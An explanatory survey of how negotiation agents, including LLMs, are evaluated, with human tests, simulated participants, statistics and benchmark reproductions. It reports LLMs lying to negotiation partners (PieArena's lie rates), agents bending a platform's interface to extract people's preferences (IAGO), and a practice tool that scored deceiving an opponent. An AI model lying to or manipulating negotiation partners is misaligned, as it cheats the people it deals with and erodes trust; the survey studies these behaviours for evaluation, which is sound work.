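One of the first agents to bargain with people was Diplomat, which Kraus and Lehmann built in the 1980s to play Diplomacy. It had adjustable personality traits that could change between games, and it partly randomised whether it kept its agreements. According to Lin and Kraus, it played well and most of its human opponents couldn't guess which player was the program. But a game of Diplomacy takes so long that the researchers ran too few to get a statistically significant result.

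Colored Trails, a test bed from the 2000s, uses a much shorter game. Players move across a board of coloured squares towards a goal. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, so players trade the chips they don't need for ones they do. The game was a compromise between two research traditions. Behavioural economists had studied people, but in very abstract games, while researchers on multi-agent systems had mostly studied programs interacting with other programs. In Colored Trails, people have a concrete task, and the evaluator can still calculate what each trade is worth.

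QOAgent was designed to bargain with people over several issues without knowing their preferences. *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents* (Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues, 2006) found that QOAgent did significantly better than people in one of the two roles, where it also reached agreement more often. In the other role, its results did not differ significantly from people's.

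Its successor, KBAgent, added learning from records of how people had bargained before. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a review, lists both agents with the same two scenarios, a job interview and a dispute over tobacco. QOAgent's results were significant in one role and KBAgent's in both. This suggests that data about real people helped, although other differences between the agents could also explain the result. Such data may be specific to the people who supplied it, so an agent that learned from students should be tested with a different group.

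### IAGO: being liked and doing well

ANAC's human-agent league ran from 2017 to 2022 on IAGO, a web platform by Mell and colleagues that let organisers recruit participants online. Negotiating on IAGO is more like a human conversation than the alternating offers protocol is. The two sides don't have to take turns, and either can propose terms for some issues and leave the others open. Both can also state preferences, send messages from a fixed menu and show emotions with emojis.

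The first two leagues found a trade-off between how well an agent did and how much people liked it. Some strategies that worked in the short term made the agent less likeable. In 2019 the organisers therefore tested whether agents could build a cooperative relationship over three negotiations with the same person. Aydoğan and colleagues describe the design:

- Each agent bargained with at least 25 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All lived in the United States and spoke English, and better results earned them more money.
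- Each negotiation covered four issues and lasted up to seven minutes.
- The parties could find good trades within each negotiation, and further ones between the first negotiation and the third.

A trade between negotiations works only if the person still trusts the agent by the third one. An agent that bargains aggressively at the start may win the first negotiation but do worse in later ones as a result, which a test with a single negotiation would miss. The points available also differed between negotiations. Agents generally scored more in the third because of how the organisers designed it, so higher scores there don't show that trust had grown. Randomising the order of the scenarios would solve this problem in a test without trades between negotiations.

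The two best agents, Dona and Draft, succeeded in an unexpected way. Dona changed the interface so that people answered its questions with the emoji buttons, and Draft made people describe their preferences in a set order. People went along with both. The organisers found this interesting but decided to keep the interface fixed in future, so that agents couldn't change the rules.

An LLM agent can do much the same without touching the interface, by writing "Before we start, please rank the four issues by importance." Asking this may be a real negotiating skill, since the answers can help both sides find a good trade, but the agent can also use them to take advantage of the person. An evaluator could run the agent with and without permission to ask such questions and compare what each side gains.

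### The 2025 pilot and its scoring rule

After IAGO, ANAC moved the league to a new interface. According to ANAC, it shows people how their utility has changed and the distribution of offers, and gives them a tool for choosing outcomes, in order to encourage rational behaviour. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also makes people behave more like programs. Somebody buying a used car has no such display, so an agent's results may differ in ordinary use.

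ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) reports on a three-day trial at an AI conference in Montreal. The 27 participants held 1,452 negotiations with automated agents, each limited to five minutes or 100 offers.

| Scenario type | Negotiations | Agreement rate | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 446 | 49% | 36.5 | 100 |
| Island | 477 | 47% | 30.9 | 93.9 |
| Grocery | 529 | 40% | 29.8 | 97.9 |

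The pilot ranked the people, who competed for up to $1,000. If someone had more than four negotiations of a type, only their best three scores for that type counted. Each person's final score was their average over the three types. The two winners scored 95.6 after 177 negotiations and 95.4 after 203.

Such a rule rewards persistence as well as skill. Suppose a player's scores are completely random, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The expected average of the best three out of n scores is then

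100 × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

| Negotiations per scenario type | Expected average of the best three |
|---|---|
| 4 | 60 |
| 10 | 82 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 60 | 97 |

Suppose a better player is equally likely to score any value from 40 to 100. This player averages 70 per negotiation, compared with 50 for the random player. But after five negotiations of each type, the better player's expected result is 80, and the random player can beat that with 20.

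The pilot's leaderboard fits this pattern. The rank correlation between the number of negotiations and the final score was 0.95 for all 27 people, and 0.89 for the 15 who had at least 20 negotiations. This doesn't prove that the winners were merely persistent, because practice may have made them better, and people doing well had more reason to continue. The average score was only about 32, so reaching 95 was harder than in the random example. For a time, a bug also repeated some scenarios for people with more than 100 negotiations, who may have benefited from recognising them.

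The rule may also have affected the agents' results by making the people they faced unusually stubborn. Once a person has three good scores, a failed negotiation does them no harm, so it makes sense to demand a great deal and hold out for it. This may be part of why fewer than half of the negotiations ended in agreement.

The best scores from unlimited attempts are still useful. They indicate how much a determined person could get out of the agents, because someone who bargains with the same agents 200 times is searching for their weaknesses. To measure how an agent does with ordinary users, an evaluator should give each person a practice round and then count a fixed number of negotiations, including the bad ones. Participants should also come from outside AI research.

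### GPT-5 against business students

The human tests in *PieArena* avoided the problem of repeated attempts, because each student could make only one deal. Zhu and colleagues recruited students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. The students negotiated against the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which is now old. One task was to negotiate the price of a property, and the other was to negotiate a job offer.

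| | Property | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 1 | 7 |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| GPT-5's extra planning modules | In about half of the sessions | Always |
| Setting | In class | Take-home assignment after coaching |
| Sessions / deals | 89 / 82 | 55 / 51 |
| Deals in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| Student's share of the joint gain | 39.7% | 53.8% |

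In the property task, GPT-5 got significantly more than the students. It took 58% of the gain with an ordinary prompt and 62% with the extra modules, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 outperformed the students, but GPT-5 was always the buyer, which weakens the evidence. If the scenario favours buyers, a student in that role might also have taken 60%. To rule this out, the researchers needed pairs of students to bargain over the same property. They had 23 pairs of students negotiate with each other, but over a job offer.

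In the job task, students played both roles and got a slightly larger share than GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. With this sample size, the test would probably have detected a medium-sized advantage but could have missed a small one. The students in the job task had also just been coached on this kind of negotiation and worked at home instead of in class, so the results don't show that people are better at negotiations with several issues than at haggling. A take-home test also needs a check that participants aren't getting help from an LLM.

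Both main analyses included only negotiations that ended in a deal. About 92% of all negotiations did, so excluding the rest probably made little difference, but an agent that often drove people away would look better than it should.

Business students are a demanding comparison. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which professionals did not significantly outperform students with some negotiation training. Testing an agent against such students doesn't show how it would treat someone who has never haggled and may need more protection.

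### PieArena's measures beyond the deal

Zhu and colleagues also measured behaviour that can't be seen in the final deal, but only in negotiations between LLMs. One LLM judge counted lies by comparing each message with the speaker's private instructions. A lie could be an invented fact (such as a boss's refusal) or a false statement about the speaker's own limits or the rules. Another judge rated how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business, based on its integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct.

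With ordinary prompts, Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 and Grok 4 about 11. Several models lied more when they negotiated only a price. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, told 50 lies per 100 messages in a price negotiation, compared with 23 in negotiations over several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival quotes are harder to check in price negotiations.

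Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the gain, and those with a better reputation than their opponents tended to get a smaller one. This resembles IAGO's trade-off between success and likeability. Both associations were small, at about two percentage points for a typical difference between models. They don't prove that lying gets a model a larger share, because a model that bargains hard may lie more and also get more for other reasons.

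The judges agreed reasonably well with two people who scored 96 of the transcripts, with correlations of 0.76 for lies and 0.73 for reputation. But these two people had not taken part in the negotiations. A partner who believes a lie may rate the liar more highly than an observer who knows the facts would. To learn how people feel about an agent, an evaluator has to ask the people who bargained with it.

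Some of the other measures were purely technical. GPT-5.2 always calculated the value of its own deal correctly, while the older GPT-4.1 did so only 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 formatted its final answer correctly in only 68% of cases, and many of the failures were valid answers with an added explanation. A person would hardly notice the addition, so evaluators should count formatting errors separately from bargaining mistakes.

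### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Many people will bargain with an AI's help instead of leaving everything to it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of help with 243 people in 81 groups of three. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old.

The game is similar to Colored Trails but has no board. Three players hold chips of different colours, and each privately values the colours differently. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

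Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help:

- An adviser recommends a move, which the player can use, change or ignore.
- A coach comments on a move that the player has already drafted.
- A delegate makes the move itself, and the player can't veto it.

Players could also decline the help on any turn, and their opponents couldn't see whether they had used it. The effect in the table is the change in the group's result compared with groups that had no AI, as a share of the largest possible joint gain.

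| Kind of help | Share of proposals made with AI | Effect on the group's result | p-value after correction | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 55% | +0.006 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | 43% | +0.026 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | 49% | +0.084 | 0.10 | 19% |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. People liked the adviser best, often because it left them in control, but only the delegate seemed to improve results. The abstract describes the delegate's effect as significant, but the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help, so the effect could be due to chance.

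The comparison groups came from an earlier study, which adds further uncertainty. Zhu, Thain and colleagues matched its recruitment, pay and interface, but they couldn't randomly assign people to play with or without AI. The groups without AI achieved 0.537 of the possible gain. Adding the estimated effect gives about 0.62 for groups with a delegate, which is more than the 0.595 that three AI players achieved in simulation. That would be surprising, because people still made half of the proposals themselves.

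The researchers attribute this to people filtering out good advice. Among players who asked the adviser for a proposal, 29% changed it before sending it, more often to a smaller trade than a larger one. Only 31% of those who consulted the coach about a proposal then changed it. When players consulted the coach about someone else's offer, they kept their first decision on whether to accept it 96% of the time.

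This can't be the whole explanation. Accepted proposals made with the adviser's help created nearly as much joint gain per trade as the delegate's (3.20 versus 3.29), and there were about as many of them. The difference was larger for proposals people made without help, which created 3.11 in games with a delegate and 2.68 in games with an adviser. The delegate's offers may have encouraged other players to propose better trades, or stronger players may have chosen to play without help when the only alternative was to give up control. Requiring randomly chosen players to use the delegate would help separate these explanations.

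Time pressure may also have mattered. Players had 60 seconds per proposal, and the AI took about 11 seconds to answer. This left people less time to consider its advice but didn't affect players who had delegated the move. A faster model might make the adviser more useful.

How well an agent bargains alone therefore doesn't show how much it will help a person who can overrule it. If people will use the agent as an adviser, the evaluator has to test the person and the agent together, and compare their results with those of similar people working alone and of the agent working alone. ANAC (2026) plans a similar test for 2027, a Hybrid Intelligence league in which a person and an agent team up against a third party and share a score.

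### Replacing people with programs

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for substitutes. One is the peer-designed agent, a program that somebody writes to bargain as they would. An evaluator can run it thousands of times. In the subtitle of *Automated Agents that Proficiently Negotiate with People*, Lin, Oshrat and Kraus (2012) asked whether such agents could keep people out of the evaluation loop.

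Lin and Kraus insisted in their review that an agent meant for people has to be tested with people, and that programs are not enough even if people designed them to have human limitations. They also observed that people don't always design agents to follow equilibrium strategies, so a peer-designed agent may be more realistic than a perfectly rational one.

Peer-designed agents should work best for decisions that their designers can foresee, such as rejecting any deal that gives the other side twice as much. They are less suitable for testing how people react to an insult, a joke or a fourth offer in a row with no concession. Designers may also mispredict their own behavior. Someone whose program accepts 0.16 may angrily reject it in a real negotiation.

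LLMs that simulate people can respond to free text, which a typical peer-designed agent can't. The 2026 human-agent league used them to decide which agents would face real people. This round was optional in an early version of the call for submissions, depending on the number of entrants, but ANAC made it a fixed stage in the later version. Agents first bargained with "personality-adjusted verified LLM negotiators", and the selected ones then negotiated with human participants recruited online. ANAC doesn't explain in the call how it verified the simulated people.

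An LLM may not bargain like a person by default. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people agreed on more even prices than two small OpenAI models did. In *PieArena*, pairs of students created less joint gain than some pairs of LLMs and more than others. People in the chip game made smaller trades than the AI suggested, and groups without AI favoured even swaps, such as one chip for one chip.

None of these studies prompted the LLMs to imitate people, so they are only indirect evidence about ANAC's simulated negotiators. A personality prompt might make a model behave more like a person, or it might produce a caricature, such as a "stubborn" negotiator that never gives in. Matching the average price that people agree on isn't enough, because simulated negotiators could do that and still never walk away in anger.

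The best test of a simulation is whether agents rank in the same order against simulated people as against real ones. An evaluator could run ten varied agents against both groups and compare the rankings, separately for utility and for ratings by the other side. The ten should include a very tough agent, a very generous one and one that writes rudely, because simulated people are most likely to react unrealistically to extreme behaviour. The evaluator could also compare how often each group rejects lopsided offers and how often negotiations fail.

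If evaluators also use the simulation to choose which agents to test with people, they may drop an agent that people would have liked and never find out. Suppose there are 19 agents and enough money to test eight with people. The evaluator could test the six that did best in the simulation and two chosen at random from the other 13. If the random two do as well with people as the six, the simulation isn't selecting the right agents.

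### What the 2026 league can tell evaluators of LLMs

The league ended in August 2026. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) lists 19 teams for the official competition and mentions separate winners for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation. Separate awards make sense given the trade-off seen in IAGO's leagues.

The results apply only to small models. According to ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation*, every LLM-based agent had to use the same 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and teams could change only the prompts and settings or combine the model with a hand-written strategy. These rules made the contest fairer, but a frontier model might do much better with people, or be much better at manipulating them.

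The practice materials also differed from the official test. They included seven of the eight scenarios from the 2011 final, among them Nice or Die. The testing tool reported how well an agent misled its opponent's model of the agent's preferences. In the official test, ANAC ranked agents by the utility they achieved with people and also collected people's opinions of them. A team that tried to raise its agent's deception score may have lowered the utility the agent achieved with people.

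One of the example agents would be a useful baseline for other human tests. It makes the same offers as Boulware but adds ready-made messages, such as a remark that a price of 20 is too high. People may find a silent opponent strange, so this agent is a fairer comparison for an LLM than Boulware alone. If people get the same deals from this agent and the LLM but prefer the LLM, the preference comes from the LLM's conversation.

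### When to test with people and what to ask them

Programs are enough for finding bugs, checking that an agent stays within its budget and measuring how it does against other programs. Tests with people are indispensable in these cases:

- The agent will bargain with people or advise them.
- The developer wants to claim that it bargains as well as people do.
- The evaluation is meant to measure trust, satisfaction or the effect of messages.
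- An evaluator wants to use simulated people and has not yet compared them with real ones.

To support a claim about human-level bargaining, an evaluator needs people to play the agent's role as well as its opponent's. In the property task, for example, some students should have played the buyer against other students, so that the agent and the human buyers faced the same kind of seller under the same conditions.

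Ratings can't replace utilities, because people often don't know how good a deal they could have got, as the fairness ratings in Anthropic's Project Deal suggest. But utilities can't show whether someone felt cheated either. These subjective measures would cover most of what matters:

| Measure | How to collect it | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the deal | Ask once after the negotiation and again after showing what else was possible | A large drop means the person was content only because they didn't know |
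| Fairness | Ask how fairly the other side behaved, separately from how fair the deal was | People may accept a poor deal from a polite agent |
| Trust | List the agent's factual claims and ask which ones the person believed | Comparing the answers with the facts reveals lies that worked |
| Willingness to deal again | Let the person choose between this agent and another for the next paid negotiation | A choice with money at stake is stronger evidence than a rating |
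| Effort and control | Ask the person whom the agent represents or advises | People may not use an agent that leaves them feeling powerless |

The evaluator should also ask people whether they thought they were dealing with a person or a program, and collect ratings from those who failed to reach a deal. Otherwise the ratings will leave out people who quit because the agent annoyed them.

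## Repetitions, statistics and reproducibility

If one agent averages 0.70 and another 0.68, the first may be better or just luckier. LLMs and many classical agents choose partly at random, so the same pairing in the same scenario can end differently each time. An evaluator has to measure this variation before ranking the agents.

### The 2011 final, run 3 times and 30 times

ANAC ran its 2011 final three times and ranked BRAMAgent fourth. Baarslag and colleagues later ran the same final 30 times, for a total of 13,440 negotiations, and BRAMAgent dropped to sixth.

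| Place | Agent | Average utility | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.745–0.752 |
| 2 | Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.738–0.742 |
| 3 | IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.685–0.688 |
| 4 | AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.679–0.683 |
| 5 | TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.679–0.682 |
| 6 | BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.678–0.682 |
| 7 | Nice Tit-For-Tat | 0.678 | 0.675–0.681 |
| 8 | ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.614–0.619 |

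The agents in places four to seven were statistically indistinguishable, so BRAMAgent's original fourth place meant little. Three runs were too few to show this. AgentK2's interval is about ±0.002 with 30 runs but would be about ±0.012 with three, and only 0.008 separates third place from seventh.

To calculate the intervals, Baarslag and colleagues averaged each agent's utility within each of the 30 tournaments and measured how much those averages varied. The intervals therefore cover the agents' random choices and chance effects in the set-up. They show that HardHeaded would very probably win again if the same eight agents met in the same eight scenarios.

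The intervals don't account for the choice of scenarios. HardHeaded scored higher than Gahboninho in four scenarios and lower in the other four. Without the Camera scenario, Gahboninho would have won by 0.750 to 0.740. Treating the eight scenarios as a random sample of possible scenarios gives an interval of about −0.05 to 0.07 for HardHeaded's lead, so the final is very weak evidence of which agent would do better in new scenarios. The intervals also don't account for the choice of opponents, which could change the winner too.

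Running the same eight scenarios another 30 times would hardly narrow that wider interval. An evaluator with a fixed budget should usually run many scenarios, with only a few repetitions of each.

### Comparing agents on the same negotiations

A fair comparison of two agents can follow these steps:

1. Draw a set of scenarios, and run both agents in each one against the same opponents and in both roles.
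2. Repeat each negotiation a few times and average the results, so that each agent has one score per scenario.
3. Subtract one agent's score from the other's in each scenario.
4. Report the average difference with an interval.

The third step matters because scenarios often differ far more than agents do. These scores are invented:

| Scenario | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
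| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

If the evaluator treats the two columns as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for A's lead is −0.18 to 0.26, which is too wide to show whether A is ahead. The interval for the paired differences is 0.02 to 0.06, so A is clearly ahead.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to poker between ten LLMs. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, so that neither could win just by getting better cards.

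They calculated intervals with a bootstrap. A program draws a new sample from the results at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Hands within a 100-hand episode were not independent, because the models could see earlier ones, so the researchers drew whole episodes instead of single hands. For negotiations, the evaluator should similarly draw whole scenarios, because repeated runs of one scenario don't show how results vary across scenarios.

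Even with 20,000 hands per pair, the intervals of three of the four lowest-ranked models partly overlapped. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest shifting games from lopsided pairs to close ones. An evaluator who does this should fix the stopping rule in advance, since stopping as soon as one agent pulls ahead makes chance leads look like real differences.

### Correcting for several comparisons

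A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the agents were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. But comparing every pair of eight agents takes 28 tests, so even if they were all equally good, about 1.4 of the tests would be significant on average.

The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of at least one false positive to 5%. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first value above its threshold and counts that comparison and all later ones as not significant.

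Suppose an evaluator compares an LLM agent with five baselines and gets these p-values, which are invented:

| Baseline | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first offer that beats the reservation value | 0.004 | 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.0100 | Yes |
| Conceder Linear | 0.011 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| Boulware | 0.020 | 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167 | No, stop here |
| Same model with a plain prompt | 0.030 | – | No |
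| MiCRO | 0.200 | – | No |

Without a correction, the agent would appear to differ from four baselines instead of two. The simpler Bonferroni method, which compares every p-value with 0.01, would have found only one difference.

The evaluator should list the comparisons before seeing the results. Someone who tries twenty metrics and reports the best three has made twenty comparisons.

### Timeouts, invalid moves and misread deals

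An agent can score badly because it bargains badly, replies too slowly (as DeepSeek-R1 70B did in the freight-market tournament), or writes an offer that the program can't parse.

The rules determine the penalty for a timeout or an invalid move. In *Game Arena*, a chess model that made an illegal move got three retries and then lost the game, while a second illegal action in poker only became a check or a fold. An evaluator should publish these rules along with the number of timeouts and invalid moves. It also helps to report the average gain over all attempts, which is what a user would get, and the average over valid attempts, which is closer to a measure of bargaining ability.

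Some recorded failures are errors in the evaluation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the August 2026 study of negotiation protocols, had pairs of LLM agents divide two goods in free text. The measured success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 70% in a first run and 90% in a new run of 30 negotiations, after the researchers corrected how their program recognised acceptances. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements, so the true rate was about 97%. In one of the two, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. Reading every failure and a sample of the successes is an easy way to catch such errors.

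### Why a single rating hides cycles

Many LLM leaderboards use Elo, a rating system from chess. As *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) sets out, it predicts an agent's chance of winning from the difference between two ratings:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Elo predicts that an agent rated 100 points above its opponent will win about 64% of the time. If A is rated above B and B above C, Elo always predicts that A will beat C.

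Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. After equal numbers of games, all three have the same rating, so Elo wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that a system that rates each player with one number can't represent these cycles. Such a rating would also miss the cycle of best switches in the 2011 payoff matrix.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that redundant entries can also distort Elo ratings. If a second copy of B joins the three agents above, A gets an extra opponent it usually beats and C gets an extra one it usually loses to. A now comes first and C last, although C still beats A 70% of the time.

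Some alternatives handle cycles or copies better. Nash averaging treats the choice of agent as a game and derives ratings from its equilibrium, so adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the ratings. Voting rules treat the results as votes. Smith and colleagues used Elo for the main ranking of the Concordia contest and checked it with three voting methods, including Copeland, which ranks agents by how many opponents they beat. The same three agents ranked highest under every method.

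An apparent cycle may also be noise. Three equally good agents will seem to form a cycle in a quarter of tournaments without draws, so the evaluator should first check that each result in the cycle is statistically significant.

### The scoreable-games benchmark

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduces a set of scoreable games. In the base game, six parties discuss plans for a sports complex, with five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total that it needs. The parties talk for 24 rounds, and then the developer proposes a final deal. It passes if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the developer and one other party with a veto.

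Two teams at the University of Amsterdam have tried to reproduce the results. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues examined whether the benchmark supports objective comparisons between models. The table shows how often the final deal passed in five versions of the game. Pollo and colleagues ran each of the last three models in the table 20 times per version and took GPT-4's figures from the original study.

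| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base, rewritten | 86% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Pollo and colleagues conclude that model comparison is ambiguous because the ranking depends on the game. This is true of GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small, which average 43% and 41% but are strong in different games. With 20 runs, however, only their difference in Game 3 is clearly larger than chance would explain. Other comparisons are less ambiguous. For example, Qwen2.5-72B beat GPT-4o-mini in every version.

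A simple program also did well. In it, each party in turn improves the current deal for itself, taking the issues in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum. The program's deals passed in 63% to 83% of runs across the four games tested, and more often than GPT-4o-mini's in every game.

An **ablation** removes parts of a system to see which matter. The original study tested only some combinations of the prompt's reasoning steps, such as considering what others prefer. Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four steps on two models. GPT-4o-mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 80% to 95%. With 20 runs per combination, chance alone could explain Qwen's range but not GPT-4o-mini's. A prompt chosen because it suits one model can therefore put another at a disadvantage.

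**Leakage detection.** In the original study, GPT-4 judged how often agents revealed their secret scores. Pollo and colleagues found that most of the leaks in their own runs came from a flaw in the program, which sent a model's private notes to everyone if the model omitted the marker around its public answer. Llama-3-8B's leakage rate fell from 69% to zero after they fixed this. But their replacement test mainly checks for misplaced markers and forbidden keywords, so it could miss scores that an agent reveals in ordinary sentences.

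The repaired code also counts unreadable runs as failures and leaves them out of the success rate. Llama-2-13B succeeded in 8% of its valid runs, but 40% of its runs were invalid, so it succeeded in 5% of all runs.

### Negotiating without the other parties

In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) asked whether the benchmark requires negotiation. They gave the developer the public description of the game and had it propose a final deal without hearing from anyone.

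With GPT-4o-mini, the deal passed in 9 of 10 runs when the developer answered in one step and in 8 of 10 when it had six steps to think. The full six-party negotiation also succeeded in 8 of 10. The public description reveals a lot, including that the Environmental League fears harm to dolphins and that other cities want compensation. The other parties don't vote, because the program accepts a deal for them whenever it meets their minimum.

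Success rates alone and in full negotiations did not always match. With a longer prompt, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 3 of 10 runs alone and 7 of 10 with the others, though a gap of that size could be chance. When one party was greedy, Qwen2.5-32B failed alone but succeeded in 30% of full negotiations. Communication may therefore help in some versions of the game, but a high score on the base game is not evidence that communication helped.

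Repeating a run adds no information when the output is deterministic. Qwen's solo output was deterministic, so García and colleagues reported its results as "yes" or "no" instead of as a percentage.

The reproductions don't fully agree with each other. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 80% of García and colleagues' 10 runs of the base game and 55% of Pollo and colleagues' 20 runs. With so few runs, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The two papers also count different numbers of acceptable deals in the base game, 77 and 55, although the count doesn't involve an LLM. One possible reason is that the original code lowered the developer's minimum by ten points, which Pollo and colleagues chose not to do.

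### Running the same test on a second model

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites the concern that results depend on the model, so it runs its tests on both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

In one test, three agents bid in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy under these rules. With each model, the item went to the agent with the highest valuation in all 30 auctions. But the winning bid exactly matched the winner's valuation in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout and in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. A study of either model alone would have given a misleading picture of how LLMs bid.

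In the bargaining test, each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other. Both models always reached a deal when they had to use a formal protocol. A program that checked messages against the rules reduced the standard deviation of efficiency from 0.152 to 0.083 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.066 to 0.058 for Llama 4 Scout. The researchers call this their most robust finding, but with 30 negotiations per condition, the reduction for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance.

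A second model helps check whether an effect generalises, but it doesn't solve the problem of model rankings changing from game to game. The two models are also from the same family, and the study never paired them with each other. Its plan had called for at least three models from two providers, including mixed pairings.

### What to record

ANAC's organisers set out to collect the agents and scenarios as public benchmarks, which allowed researchers to rerun the 2011 final 30 times and others to test MiCRO against agents that were years old. The same code can still give different results on different hardware, because a faster computer lets an agent make more offers within a three-minute limit.

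An LLM agent needs a longer record:

| Record | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and provider, and any compression of the weights |
| Prompt | Full text, including the user's instructions |
| Scaffold | The code around the model, including memory, tools, retries and how it reads offers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, reasoning effort and maximum length of a reply |
| Time limits | Per reply and per negotiation, and what happens after a timeout |
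| Negotiations | Utilities, roles, opponents and complete transcripts, including failures |

Gaps in such records have already caused problems. The public code for the scoreable games lacked the prompts for the ablation and a fixed random seed, so the Amsterdam teams had to reconstruct the prompts and couldn't repeat the original runs exactly. The protocol study saved its bargaining transcripts but didn't record which valuations each one used, so when the researchers discovered the two misread agreements, they couldn't calculate how efficient those deals were.

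Even a complete record doesn't make an experiment repeatable if the company that hosts the model withdraws it. Evaluators can rescore the old transcripts with a new metric or a corrected scoring program, but they can't learn how the model would have responded to a new opponent, a changed prompt or a scenario with different numbers. If they suspect that a bug in the scaffold caused a result, they can't check by fixing the bug and running the test again.

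Withdrawals also break comparisons over time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues warn that withdrawals can split the network of matches that connects models' ratings. If every opponent an old model faced has disappeared, there is no common opponent through which to compare it with a new one. A few fixed opponents, such as MiCRO and an LLM with stored weights, prevent this. When a provider announces a withdrawal, evaluators should also run the old model against its likely successors while both are available.
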